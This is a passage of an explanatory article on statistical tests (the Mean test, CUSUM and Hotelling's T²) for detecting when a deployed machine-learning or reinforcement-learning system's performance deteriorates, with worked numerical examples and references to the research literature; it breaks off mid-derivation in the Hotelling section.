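# CUSUM and Hotelling tests for detecting when a machine-learning system's performance deteriorates

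## The monitoring problem and the simple mean test

CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum") and Hotelling's test are classical statistical methods for deciding whether an average has changed. Harold Hotelling published his test in 1931. E. S. Page published CUSUM in 1954, and it became very popular in industrial quality control. A similar problem arises in machine learning, where a trained system that worked well last month may work less well today. The people who run it want to find out early, often from its results alone. Researchers who propose new methods for this use CUSUM and Hotelling's test as baselines, meaning established methods that a new one ought to beat. An even simpler baseline is to track the average of the results and raise an alarm when it drops too far. This requires only elementary statistics and introduces most of the terms needed for the other two tests.

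### A system that has stopped learning

*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) sets out the problem for reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The developers have trained the agent, frozen it and deployed it, and they cannot let it resume learning when something goes wrong. An autonomous car that starts to behave oddly with a passenger inside, for example, should not begin exploring new ways to drive. Greenberg's plain-language summary of the work lists possible problems for such a system, including unfamiliar weather, worn brakes and roads in a region where it has never driven. Early warning gives a human driver time to take over, or lets the developers stop the system and investigate.

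The same problem occurs with language models. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes this to three bugs in the infrastructure that serves the models. The early complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in user feedback, and Anthropic began investigating only in late August, about three weeks after the first bug was introduced.

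In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward at every time-step, a number that is higher when things go better. An episode is one complete run of a task, from start to reset, and consists of T time-steps. In HalfCheetah, a simulation where the agent must make a two-dimensional cheetah run as fast as possible, T is 1,000. The sum of the rewards over an episode is its return. Deterioration means doing worse than the reference data, which are results recorded while the system was known to work properly. Greenberg and Mannor recorded between 3,000 and 10,000 reference episodes for each of their simulated tasks.

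### The Mean test on an 80% pass rate

The Mean test raises an alarm when the unweighted average of results over a recent stretch of data, called the lookback window, falls below a threshold. Suppose an agent gets 100 tasks a day and has an 80% chance of passing each one, whatever the results of the others. The tasks are then independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Each task is an episode with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so the mean return for the day is the day's pass rate.

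The daily rate still wobbles. Its standard deviation, the typical distance between one day's rate and the long-run 80%, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or 4 percentage points. A day at 76% is nothing out of the ordinary. To choose a threshold, the operator first decides how often to put up with an alarm on a good day. If the answer is 5%, the threshold lies 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, because a bell curve has 5% of its area beyond that point:

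80 − 1.645 × 4 ≈ 73.4.

The number of passes must be whole, so the alarm goes off at 73 or fewer. The exact probability of this on a day when performance hasn't changed is about 5.6%, which is close enough to 5%. An alarm when nothing has changed is a false alarm, and the false alarm rate is the probability of at least one in a stated period. Here the period is one day and the rate is 5%.

If the true pass rate falls from 80% to 75%, the standard deviation of the daily rate becomes 4.3 points and the threshold is 1.6 points below the new mean. The daily rate then falls below the threshold only about 36% of the time, so the Mean test misses the deterioration on most days. The probability that a test detects a deterioration that is present is called its power.

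The standard deviation of 4 points assumes that the measurements are independent. In general, the variance of the mean of n measurements is the sum of all the cells in their covariance matrix, Σ, divided by n². Each diagonal cell of Σ contains the variance of one measurement, and every other cell contains the covariance of a pair, which is positive when the two tend to be high together or low together. With 100 independent tasks, each diagonal cell is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and every other cell is zero, so the variance of the mean is 16 / 10,000 = 0.0016, and its square root is the 0.04 from before. Positive covariances would increase the variance, and a threshold of 73.4% would then produce more false alarms than the operator planned for.

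A mean shift is a change in averages that leaves Σ unchanged. Hotelling's test and the usual form of CUSUM are both designed to detect mean shifts. A pass rate's variance depends on its mean, so the mean can't change alone, but treating a move from 4.0 to 4.3 points as a mean shift is still a good approximation.

The 80% is itself an estimate. If it comes from 1,000 reference tasks, its standard error is about 1.3 points. That hardly matters for a test on one day's results, but it matters a good deal for a test on a week's results, which have a standard deviation of only 1.5 points. In the weekly test, an operator who treats the 80% as exact and aims for 5% false alarms will get about 10%, averaged over possible reference samples. Longer windows therefore need more reference data. The estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of reference episodes, and Greenberg and Mannor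 found that 300 episodes already gave reasonable results in HalfCheetah.

### How long a window

Averaging over more data increases the test's power. With a seven-day window, the Mean test uses 700 tasks, the standard deviation drops to 1.5 points, and the 5% threshold rises to about 77.5%. If performance falls to 75%, the seven-day mean is below the threshold about 94% of the time.

But the 94% applies only after a week, when all the results in the window come from after the fall. On the first day, six-sevenths of them still come from before it. The table gives the chance that the window's average is below its threshold on a given day, for the slight fall to 75% and for a collapse to 60%.

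| Days since the fall | One-day window, fall to 75% | Seven-day window, fall to 75% | One-day window, fall to 60% | Seven-day window, fall to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 12% | over 99% | 59% |
| 2 | 36% | 25% | over 99% | 98% |
| 3 | 36% | 41% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5 | 36% | 75% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 7 | 36% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

The short window is better for the collapse because it almost always detects it on day one. For the slight fall, the long window is less likely than the short one to have detected it at first, but more likely from the third day and much more likely by the end of the week. No single length is right for both, and the operator doesn't know in advance which kind of fall is coming.

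How much data does a given fall require? To detect a fall of size δ with 80% power and a 5% threshold, the window must hold roughly

n = ((1.645 σ₀ + 0.84 σ₁) / δ)²

tasks, where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single task before and after the fall. For the fall from 80% to 75% this gives about 420 tasks, a little over four days. For half that fall, from 80% to 77.5%, it gives about 1,630 tasks, or sixteen days. Since δ is squared, halving the fall roughly quadruples the data. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on training models by reinforcement learning, applies the same rule to the comparison of two training methods. There the unit is a whole training run, the runs have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and each method needs 16 runs to establish a gain of 5 points and about 99 to establish a gain of 2.

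The squared term matters most when a fault affects only part of the traffic. The first of Anthropic's bugs initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Suppose the agent in the example failed every task in an affected 0.8%. Its pass rate would drop from 80% to 79.4%, and the Mean test would need about 24,000 tasks to detect that with 80% power, which would take eight months at 100 tasks a day. At the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of requests. If the agent failed every task in a share that large, its pass rate would drop to 67%, and a one-day window would detect the drop about nine times in ten. An overall average is therefore a poor way to detect a severe fault that affects a small share of requests. Anthropic handles far more than 100 requests a day, though, and it gave a different diagnosis. It said it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations", which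 did not capture what users were reporting.

In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming tool, telling the model to keep its answers short. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* reports that several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, but that one evaluation in a broader set run afterwards showed a 3% drop. With 100 tasks and a pass rate of 80%, the Mean test would miss a 3-point drop four times in five. More tasks would fix that, but only if some of them trigger the fault.

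A practical way to handle the choice of window is to run two at once. Greenberg and Mannor did this in all their simulations, with windows of 5 and 50 episodes in HalfCheetah. They made the environment worse by raising the control cost, which is the penalty on the agent's effort. The short window allowed fast detection of a 30% rise, but a 10% rise did so little damage that the long window was needed to detect it. Running two windows gives two chances of a false alarm, so the thresholds have to be stricter than they would be for either window alone.

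### One test or many

The calculation so far gives the chance of an alarm on one particular day. It suits a one-off question, such as whether an agent that worked in a simulator works as well on the real machine. Greenberg and Mannor call this the individual test, in which the operator collects a sample of fixed size, computes the average once and decides. Monitoring requires what they call the sequential test, in which the operator repeats the test on each new window as results arrive, without knowing when or whether performance will fall.

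The difference matters because the false alarms pile up. If the chance of a false alarm on any one day is α and the days are independent, the chance of at least one in k days is

1 − (1 − α)^k.

With α = 5% and k = 30, the probability of at least one false alarm is 79%. An operator who set the threshold at 73.4% and thought of it as a 5% test will get an alarm in most months even when the agent is working properly, and will soon learn to ignore the monitor.

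The average run length (ARL), a standard measure in quality control, describes the same behaviour. *CUSUM Control Charts*, part of the documentation for the statistics package JMP, defines it as the average number of observations before an alarm. The ARL depends on whether the system's performance has changed, so it has two versions. For the one-day test in the example, the ARL with no change is 1 / 0.05 = 20 days, and the ARL after a fall to 75% is 1 / 0.36, just under 3 days. The operator wants the first to be long and the second to be short. The time to an alarm can also differ widely from the average. With an ARL of 20 days, the first false alarm comes within two weeks slightly more than half the time.

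The detection delay is the time from the change to the alarm. The acceptable delay depends on the system. Greenberg and Mannor point out that training may take millions of episodes, but a monitor should often detect a change within tens of episodes, and a critical failure in less than one episode.

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted rate by the number of tests. To keep the false alarm rate under 5% over 30 days, each daily test is allowed 0.17%, which lowers the threshold from 73.4% to about 68.3%. But the daily power to detect a fall to 75% drops from 36% to 6%, and the mean detection delay grows from 3 days to 17. A seven-day window does much better under the same correction. Its threshold drops to 75.6%, and once the window has filled, it still detects the fall about 63% of the time.

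The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary for the seven-day window. Successive windows share six of their seven days, so their false alarms tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one in a month is lower than the sum of the daily chances. Greenberg and Mannor make this objection to Bonferroni in general and call it extremely conservative. It would have suited them poorly in HalfCheetah, where they ran the tests 40 times per episode and allowed a 5% false alarm rate per 50 episodes. That is 2,000 tests, nearly all on overlapping data. They instead set their thresholds by resampling the reference episodes.

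Any test can be made more powerful by letting it raise more false alarms, so a comparison of power is fair only when the tests have the same false alarm rate over the same period. In the running example, seven daily tests at 5% each catch the fall to 75% within a week about 95% of the time, and one test on the whole week's results catches it 94% of the time. But in a good week the seven daily tests have a 30% chance of a false alarm, while the weekly test has a 5% chance. If the daily threshold is lowered to 70.2%, so that both have a 5% chance, the daily tests catch the fall only 64% of the time. Greenberg and Mannor used the Mean test, CUSUM and Hotelling's test as baselines, and tuned all three on the same reference data and to the same false alarm rate as their own tests.

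### Why people use the mean

Greenberg calls the mean reward the natural statistic for comparing two groups of episodes. It takes one line of code to compute, and it is in units people already care about, so a manager or regulator can understand "the pass rate fell from 80% to 74%" without explanation. The mean also shows whether performance rose or fell, so the operator in the example, who worries about falls, can put the whole 5% false-alarm rate on that side. If the alarm also had to go off when the agent improved, half of the 5% would go to the upper side, the lower threshold would drop to 72.2%, and the power to detect a fall to 75% would drop from 36% to 26%.

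Comparing mean scores is well established in research. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) explains how to decide whether one learning algorithm is better than another. The experimenter trains each algorithm several times with different random seeds, scores every trained agent by its average return over, for example, 20 evaluation episodes, and then tests the two sets of scores against each other. The paper recommends Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between the two means by an estimate of its standard error and does not assume that the two sets have equal variance. In a comparison of two well-known algorithms on HalfCheetah, with 192 training runs of each, the means differed by 0.93 standard deviations. Colas and colleagues calculated that 10 to 15 runs of each algorithm would give 80% power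 to detect a difference of that size. They also found that when scores have a skewed distribution, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% can have a real rate of about 10%, and they advise using a stricter nominal level, such as 1%, when in doubt. The same advice applies to a monitoring threshold calculated from a normal distribution.

Greenberg and Mannor cite this guide as an example of the common practice of comparing mean rewards, though its setting differs somewhat from monitoring. Colas and colleagues compare many training runs of two algorithms, and their main concern is variation between runs. That variation doesn't arise in monitoring, which compares one frozen agent with its own past. Both methods reduce each episode to a single number, its return. Returns from separate episodes are often close to independent even when the rewards within an episode are strongly correlated,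 in which case the textbook formulas apply to the returns. The drawback is delay, since an episode's return is not available until the episode ends.

Some researchers now compare algorithms with statistics other than the plain mean. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises work by Agarwal and colleagues on Atari 100k, a benchmark of video games. They found a false positive rate above 50% when comparing only point estimates from 5 runs per game, and proposed the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the runs before averaging. This reduces the effect of a few extreme runs on a comparison. It seems a bad choice for monitoring, at least for single episodes, because the worst episodes are often the ones the operator wants to hear about. In the running example, it could not distinguish a pass rate of 80% from one of 75%, because all the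 failures would lie in the bottom quarter and the interquartile mean of the individual results would be 100% in both cases.

The plain mean is a sensible default, but it gives every result inside the window equal weight, however noisy, and ignores results outside it. For example, an agent that passes 74% of its tasks for three days in a row never falls below the one-day threshold of 73.4%, although 222 passes out of 300 is well below the 76.2% threshold for a three-day window.

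## The CUSUM test

CUSUM keeps a running sum that goes up after a result more typical of a deteriorated system and down after a result more typical of a healthy one. The sum never drops below zero, and the test raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold. Because the sum accumulates weak evidence across results, CUSUM would flag the agent that passes 74% of its tasks day after day.

### From Wald's test to Page's

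The sum comes from the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Abraham Wald published in 1945 as a way to choose between two hypotheses with as little data as possible. Suppose the agent's pass rate is either 80% or 75%. The probability of a failure is 0.20 at the higher rate and 0.25 at the lower one, so a failure is 1.25 times as likely if the rate has fallen. A pass is 0.75 / 0.80 = 0.9375 times as likely. Multiplying these factors over all the tasks so far gives the likelihood ratio. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, in which each failure adds ln 1.25 = 0.223 and each pass subtracts 0.065.

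Wald's test has two thresholds. If the sum reaches the upper one, the tester concludes that the rate has fallen, and if it reaches the lower one, that it hasn't. Otherwise, the tester runs another task. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, Wald's formulas put the thresholds at ln(0.80 / 0.05) = 2.77 and ln(0.20 / 0.95) = −1.56. The test then needs about 260 tasks on average if the rate has fallen and about 190 if it hasn't, whereas the Mean test needed a fixed 420 for the same error rates. In 1948, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that, for i.i.d. observations, no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis (cited in Bartroff and Tartakovsky's 2024 review, *Beyond boundaries*).

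The SPRT doesn't suit monitoring because it can end with the verdict "no change" before a fault begins. Removing the lower threshold doesn't help much, because the sum keeps falling while the system performs well. After 1,000 tasks at an 80% pass rate, the sum would be at about −7. If the pass rate then fell to 75%, the sum would take about 950 more tasks to return to zero.

Page's solution was to reset the sum to zero whenever it goes negative. CUSUM is in effect a chain of SPRTs with lower threshold zero and upper threshold b. Whenever a test ends in "no change", a new one starts, and the chain ends only when the sum reaches b.

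Bartroff and Tartakovsky derive the same rule in a second way. The operator doesn't know when a change began, if it did. For every possible starting point, one could add up the log-likelihood ratios since then and take the largest total. If Z_n is the log-likelihood ratio of the latest result, the largest total W_n obeys

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + Z_n).

With each new result, the best starting point stays the same unless the running total has gone negative, in which case the best starting point is after the latest result. The test therefore needs to store only one number to search over every possible date of the change.

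For the agent, the average step at a pass rate of 80% is

0.20 × 0.223 − 0.80 × 0.065 = −0.0070,

so the sum keeps sinking back to zero. (The calculation uses unrounded logarithms.) At 75% the average step is +0.0074, and the sum tends to climb. The average step is zero at a pass rate of about 77.6%.

### The sum for normally distributed results

For results that follow a bell curve, the first step is to standardise them. Let z_t be the result at time t minus the reference mean, divided by the reference standard deviation. While the system works, z_t has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After a mean shift of δ standard deviations downwards, it has mean −δ and the same standard deviation. The log-likelihood ratio of one result is then

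−(z_t + δ)² / 2 + z_t² / 2 = −δz_t − δ² / 2 = δ(−z_t − δ / 2).

Dividing by δ only changes the scale. This gives the usual form of CUSUM for detecting a fall,

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} − z_t − k), with k = δ / 2.

Here −z_t is the standardised shortfall and k is the allowance. The allowance is half the shift δ because the bell curves for "no change" and "shifted by δ" cross halfway between their means. A result below the crossing point is more likely after the shift than before it, and the reverse is true above it. With this choice, the average step is −k before the change and +k after it.

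Here is a series of nine results with k = 0.5, which suits a shift of one standard deviation, and b = 4.

| t | z_t | Step (−z_t − 0.5) | C_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | −0.9 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 6 | −1.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 7 | −0.7 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 8 | −1.4 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| 9 | −1.3 | 0.8 | 4.1 |

The alarm goes off at the ninth result, although no single value is below −2. Since δ is 1 here, C_t equals the log-likelihood ratio, so the last six results are about 60 times (e^4.1) as likely after a shift of one standard deviation as without one. This ratio overstates the evidence somewhat, because CUSUM uses the starting point that makes the ratio largest.

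The sum was last zero at the third result, so the change is estimated to have begun at the fourth. The size of the change can be estimated from the same sum, which rose by 4.1 over the next six results, after an allowance of 0.5 was subtracted each time. The new mean is therefore about −(0.5 + 4.1 / 6) = −1.18.

Neither estimate is very reliable. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, has an example in which the mean of a process rises from 50 to about 56.5 after the seventh observation. The CUSUM raises an alarm at the twelfth, but its last zero is at the first, which dates the change to the second observation, six too early. Including observations from before the change also lowers the estimate of the new mean to 55.2. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university course, gives an example in which the change comes at the eleventh sample but the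 last zero dates it to the eighth. In both cases the sum happened to be above zero already when the change came. An operator looking for the cause of an alarm should check what happened for some time before and after the estimated date.

### Run lengths and the choice of b

A higher b means fewer false alarms and a longer detection delay. CUSUM is usually compared with the chart that Walter Shewhart introduced in industrial quality control, which raises an alarm when a single value is more than three standard deviations from the mean. The one-day Mean test works the same way, but with a looser limit and on one side only. The textbook chapter gives the ARL of a three-sigma chart and of a two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and b = 5, which uses one sum for falls and another for rises.

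| Shift (standard deviations) | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM | CUSUM with head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370.4 | 465.4 | 430.4 |
| 0.5 | 155.2 | 38.0 | 28.7 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The two charts have slightly different false alarm rates. To match them, the three-sigma chart's limits could be widened to 3.07 standard deviations, which would give it an ARL of about 465 when there is no shift. It would then take an average of about 52 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation, five times as many as CUSUM. For a shift of three standard deviations, it would take 2.1, compared with 2.6 for CUSUM. CUSUM is therefore much better for small shifts and a little worse for very large ones. According to the chapter, people often run both charts together.

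The last column shows a refinement by Lucas and Crosier from 1982. They start both sums at b/2, so that an alarm comes sooner if something is already wrong. If nothing is wrong, the sums soon drop to zero and the head start has little effect. The head start makes sense just after an operator has repaired a system and put it back into service, in case the repair didn't work.

An operator who worries only about falls needs only one of the two sums. The false alarms of the two sums add up, so dropping one doubles the ARL with no change, from 465 to about 930, and the delay in detecting a fall hardly changes. For a single sum, Bourazas gives an approximation due to David Siegmund:

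ARL ≈ (e^(2kB) − 2kB − 1) / (2k²), with B = b + 1.166.

The 1.166 corrects for the sum moving in jumps. Replacing k with k − s and keeping b unchanged gives the ARL after a fall of s standard deviations. For the settings in the worked series, the formula gives one false alarm about every 340 observations and a delay of about 8 observations for a fall of one standard deviation.

Because the ARL with no change grows exponentially with b, raising b makes false alarms much rarer while adding relatively little delay. In the table that Bourazas reproduces for k = 0.5, raising the ARL from 100 to 1,000 requires raising b from 2.85 to 5.07. By Siegmund's formula, the delay for a shift of one standard deviation then rises only from 6 observations to a little over 10.

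The formula is also useful for checking worked examples, in which the alarm often comes sooner than average. In the course's example, the true shift is 0.45 standard deviations of the plotted values, and the alarm comes at the third sample after the change. With those settings (k = 0.25 and b = 5.597), the average delay would be about 22 samples.

For the agent with 100 tasks a day, the Bonferroni correction allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm in 30 days, which corresponds to an ARL of about 600 days, or 60,000 tasks. The pass/fail CUSUM has this ARL when b is about 5.9, on the scale where a failure adds 0.223. It then detects a fall to 75% in about 690 tasks, or 7 days, compared with 17 days for the one-day Mean test. If the agent passes exactly 74 tasks every day, the sum rises by about 1.03 a day and the CUSUM raises an alarm on the sixth day. The Mean test would never raise an alarm,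 because 74% is above its corrected threshold of 68.3%.

A seven-day window with the same correction detects a fall to 75% about as quickly as CUSUM, so a well-chosen window loses little speed. But the operator has to choose the window's length well, and the same CUSUM also detects a collapse to 60% after about 115 tasks, in little more than a day.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Whether CUSUM is the optimal test for a change, as it is often described, depends on how one measures delay. Page used the average time to an alarm when the change is present from the first observation. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, used a stricter measure, the largest expected delay over all possible times of the change and all possible sequences of results before it. Among all rules whose ARL with no change is at least some number γ, he looked for the smallest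 such worst-case delay.

CUSUM's worst case is a change that comes while the sum is at zero, since a positive sum is already part of the way to the threshold. Its worst-case delay is therefore its ARL when the sum starts at zero, such as the 10.4 in the table.

Lorden proved that CUSUM is optimal in the limit. With the threshold at ln γ, on the log-likelihood scale, its ARL with no change is at least γ, and as γ grows its worst-case delay approaches

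ln γ / I,

where I is the average log-likelihood ratio of a result after the change. No other rule can improve on this by more than a share that shrinks to nothing. For a mean shift of δ standard deviations in normal data, I is δ² / 2, so halving the shift quadruples the delay, as it did for the Mean test. The threshold ln γ is safe but loose. For γ = 1,000 and a shift of one standard deviation, it gives an actual ARL of about 6,400, so in practice people take b from a table or a simulation.

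*Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) proves that CUSUM is exactly optimal, not only optimal in the limit of a large average run length (ARL). For every γ ≥ 1, if the threshold makes the ARL with no change exactly γ, CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay of any rule whose ARL with no change is at least γ.

Both results assume that the observations are independent, that they follow one known distribution before the change and another after it, and that the change is sudden and permanent. Reference data give the operator a good idea of the first distribution, but the second is usually a guess, because nobody knows in advance how the system will fail. Lorden also treated shifts of unknown size, using a different procedure. Independence is also doubtful for rewards within an episode, and positive correlation produces extra false alarms. *Change,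 dependence, and discovery* (2025) recounts how Tze Leung Lai extended the asymptotic result to dependent data in 1998. His extension requires a model of the dependence, because the steps must be the log-likelihood ratios of the dependent process.

CUSUM's optimality also depends on using the worst-case measure of delay. According to Bourazas's summary of Moustakides's theorem, CUSUM has the shortest ARL after a shift among all charts with the same ARL before it, but the head start is a counterexample if the shift is there from the beginning. It cuts the ARL after a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 to 6.4, and a small increase in b would restore the ARL before a shift while keeping most of that gain. The chart would then take slightly longer to detect a change that comes later, when the sum is back at zero. Lorden's measure includes that case, so a chart with a head start does worse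 on it. Bartroff and Tartakovsky note that no rule has the shortest expected delay for every time of change at once.

Other rules do better by other reasonable measures. In 1985, Moshe Pollak proposed averaging the detection delay over the results before the change and taking the worst case only over when the change happens. By that measure, a modified version of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is extremely close to optimal when false alarms are rare. Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points, whereas CUSUM takes the largest. In a 2009 numerical comparison cited by Bartroff and Tartakovsky, CUSUM detected early changes faster than Shiryaev–Roberts but late changes more slowly.

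Cooper and Meyn (2024), in *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM*, question how the theory counts false alarms. They give the example of a car engine that makes odd noises and loses power an hour before it seizes. If the "change" is the moment of failure, an alarm half an hour earlier is false by the usual definition, even though it is useful to the driver. They propose a penalty that depends on how early the alarm is. Under that penalty, the best step is the log-likelihood ratio plus a small constant, which amounts to a smaller allowance. Early alarms are also useful for a deployed agent whose performance slips before it fails.

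### When the true shift differs from the expected one

Setting k means choosing a shift to look for, and the choice is usually wrong to some extent. Let the true shift be s standard deviations. The average step after the change is then s − k. An ARL of γ with no change needs a threshold of roughly ln γ / (2k), so for s above k the delay is roughly

ln γ / (2k(s − k)).

The denominator is largest when k = s / 2, the rule from the derivation, and changes little near that point. With k = 0.5 and a true shift of 0.75, the delay is only about 12% longer than with the ideal k. With a true shift of 0.6 it is 80% longer, and as s approaches k the delay given by the formula goes to infinity. Cooper and Meyn derive a general version for steps that aren't the true log-likelihood ratio. Their version requires the average step to be positive after the change.

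If s is smaller than k, the average step stays negative after the change. The sum still tends to fall back to zero, though less strongly than before, and it reaches b only through a chance run of large observations. In Bourazas's example, with k = 0.5 and an ARL of 200 when there is no change, a shift of 0.25 standard deviations takes 55.9 observations to detect, compared with about 7 for a shift of 1. To show how much of that delay is due to the wrong k, the table uses Siegmund's formula to compare k = 0.5 with k = 0.125, the right value for a shift of 0.25, at equal ARLs with no change.

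| ARL with no change | Shift 0.25, k = 0.5 | Shift 0.25, k = 0.125 | Shift 1, k = 0.5 | Shift 1, k = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 56 | 43 | 7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 147 | 83 | 10 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 524 | 153 | 15 | 26 |

At an ARL of 200, most of the delay arises because the shift is small, and the wrong k adds only 13 observations. At an ARL of 10,000, the wrong k more than triples the delay. The delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL when the average step is positive, but as a power of the ARL when it is negative. For these values, that power is eventually the square root. Setting k too high therefore lengthens the delay more when the operator is stricter about false alarms.

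The agent's CUSUM has the same weakness. Its average step is zero at a pass rate of 77.6%, so after a fall to 78% the average step is still slightly negative, at −0.0012. With b at 5.9, the alarm then takes about 38 days, compared with 7 days for a fall to 75%. That delay may be acceptable if a loss of 2 points doesn't matter, but otherwise the operator should design the test for a smaller fall.

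The simplest remedy is a smaller k. It needs a higher b to keep the same false alarm rate, and it makes large shifts slower to detect. Based on the table, this trade-off often seems worthwhile, at least if false alarms must be rare. With an ARL of 10,000, changing k from 0.5 to 0.125 lengthens the delay by 11 observations for a shift of 1 and shortens it by about 370 for a shift of 0.25.

Another remedy is to run several CUSUMs in parallel with different values of k and act on the first alarm. As with two lookback windows, each then needs a stricter threshold. If the operator wants an ARL of 1,000 with no change and runs one sum with k = 0.5 and another with k = 0.125, giving each an ARL of 2,000 is enough. This is somewhat cautious, because their false alarms tend to overlap. The delay is then at most about 12 observations for a shift of 1 and 103 for a shift of 0.25, close to the 10 and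 83 that a single sum would need with the ideal k for each shift.

The third remedy is to let the data determine the size of the shift. The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) form of CUSUM takes the largest log-likelihood ratio over all possible starting points and also over all possible shifts, usually above some minimum size. For normal data, the best-fitting shift for a given starting point is just the average shortfall since then, and the statistic becomes

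(sum of the shortfalls since the starting point)² / (2 × number of results since then),

maximised over the starting point. In the worked series the maximum at the ninth result is again for a start at the fourth. It is 7.1² / 12 = 4.20, against 4.1 for the CUSUM that assumes a shift of exactly 1. Lorden proved in the same 1971 paper that this procedure is asymptotically as good, for every shift in the range, as a CUSUM designed for that particular shift.

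With a finite amount of data, searching over possible shifts as well as starting points produces large values by chance more often, so the threshold must be higher. Lorden gave a formula for a safe threshold, but Bartroff and Tartakovsky say the inequality behind it is usually overly pessimistic. The search also takes more computation. The best starting point can change as the estimated shift changes, so the program has to keep the earlier results and search through them again instead of updating a single running number. In *Sequential Change-Point Detection Procedures That are Nearly Optimal and Computationally Simple*, Lorden and Pollak describe this need for memory as a common drawback of sequential schemes. They proposed procedures that evaluate each new result using a shift estimated from earlier results, which takes less computation than the full GLR search.

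Even with these remedies, the operator can't tell from an alarm what has changed. A change in variance can also set off a CUSUM for the mean. In another of Bourazas's examples, with k = 0.5 and an ARL of 200, the standard deviation doubles while the mean stays the same, and the alarm comes after about 15 observations on average. An agent that had become erratic, with some results much better and others much worse than before, would set off the alarm even if its average reward had not changed.

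## The Hotelling test

The Mean test and CUSUM each track a single number. If an agent starts its episodes worse than before but finishes them better, its average return may stay the same, and both tests will miss the change. Hotelling's test tracks several averages at once. It measures how far they have moved from their reference values in any direction, taking into account how much they normally vary and how closely they move together.

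### From Student's t to T²

Student's t-test, the standard test for a single mean, takes the difference between the average x̄ of n measurements and a reference value μ₀ and divides it by its standard error. If s is the standard deviation of the measurements, then

t = (x̄ − μ₀) / (s / √n), and so t² = n (x̄ − μ₀)² / s².

Binghamton University's *Hotelling's T2 Test for a Single Population* describes the difference the test measures as a "statistical distance", meaning that it is corrected for the spread of the data.

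Hotelling (1931), in *The Generalization of Student's Ratio*, extended the test from one mean to p means. Now x̄ and μ₀ are vectors (lists of p numbers), and the sample covariance matrix S takes the place of s². Dividing by s² becomes multiplying by the inverse of S:

T² = n (x̄ − μ₀)′ S⁻¹ (x̄ − μ₀).

The prime turns the column of differences into a row, so the product is a single number. With p = 1, the formula reduces to t².

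If the measurements are normally distributed and their means haven't changed, T² follows a known distribution, which NIST's *Hotelling One Sample Tsquare* gives as

T² ~ ((n − 1)p / (n − p)) × F(p, n − p).

The F distribution describes the ratio of two independent estimates of the same variance. It appears here because S is an estimate and varies from sample to sample. If the operator knows the true covariance matrix Σ and uses it instead of S, T² follows the chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom, the distribution of the sum of p squared independent standard normal variables. The distribution of T² computed with S approaches this chi-square distribution as n grows.

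The one-sample formula needs more observations than there are means to test, and a monitoring window often has too few. Greenberg and Mannor's short window in HalfCheetah held only 5 episodes. The operator therefore takes μ₀ and the covariance matrix from the reference data and only x̄ from the window. Hotelling's *A Generalized T Test and Measure of Multivariate Dispersion* describes the same approach for testing bombsights during the Second World War. The testers estimated the covariances from bombs dropped in an initial period and used those estimates to judge later bombs.

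The vector can consist of different metrics from the same episode, such as a driving agent's speed, fuel use and distance from the kerb. Their units don't matter, because T² stays the same if the operator switches from metres to feet. The vector can also consist of one metric at different times. Greenberg and Mannor treat the T rewards of an episode as a single observation of a T-dimensional vector. μ₀ contains the average reward at each time-step, and Σ contains the covariance between the rewards at every pair of time-steps. The rewards within an episode can depend on each other and have different distributions, as long as the episodes themselves are independent. For a window of several episodes, the operator averages the vectors position by position. If an episode is still running, the test can use the rewards so far, with the matching parts of μ₀ and Σ.

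### Two metrics that usually move together

Suppose the operator records an agent's average reward in the first half of each episode and in the second half, and standardises both to a variance of 1. Their correlation is 0.8, because an episode that starts well usually ends well. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between a new episode's two values and the reference means. Inverting the covariance matrix gives

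T² = (d₁² + d₂² − 1.6 d₁d₂) / 0.36.

If both halves are one unit below their reference means, T² is (1 + 1 − 1.6) / 0.36 = 1.11. If the first half is one unit below and the second is one unit above, T² is (1 + 1 + 1.6) / 0.36 = 10. With two degrees of freedom, the probability that a healthy episode's T² exceeds x is e^(−x/2), so the 5% threshold is −2 ln 0.05 = 5.99. The test therefore flags the second case but not the first. About 57% of healthy episodes have a T² of at least 1.11, and only 0.7% reach 10.

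The reason is easier to see in terms of the sum and the difference of the two values. The same formula can take the form

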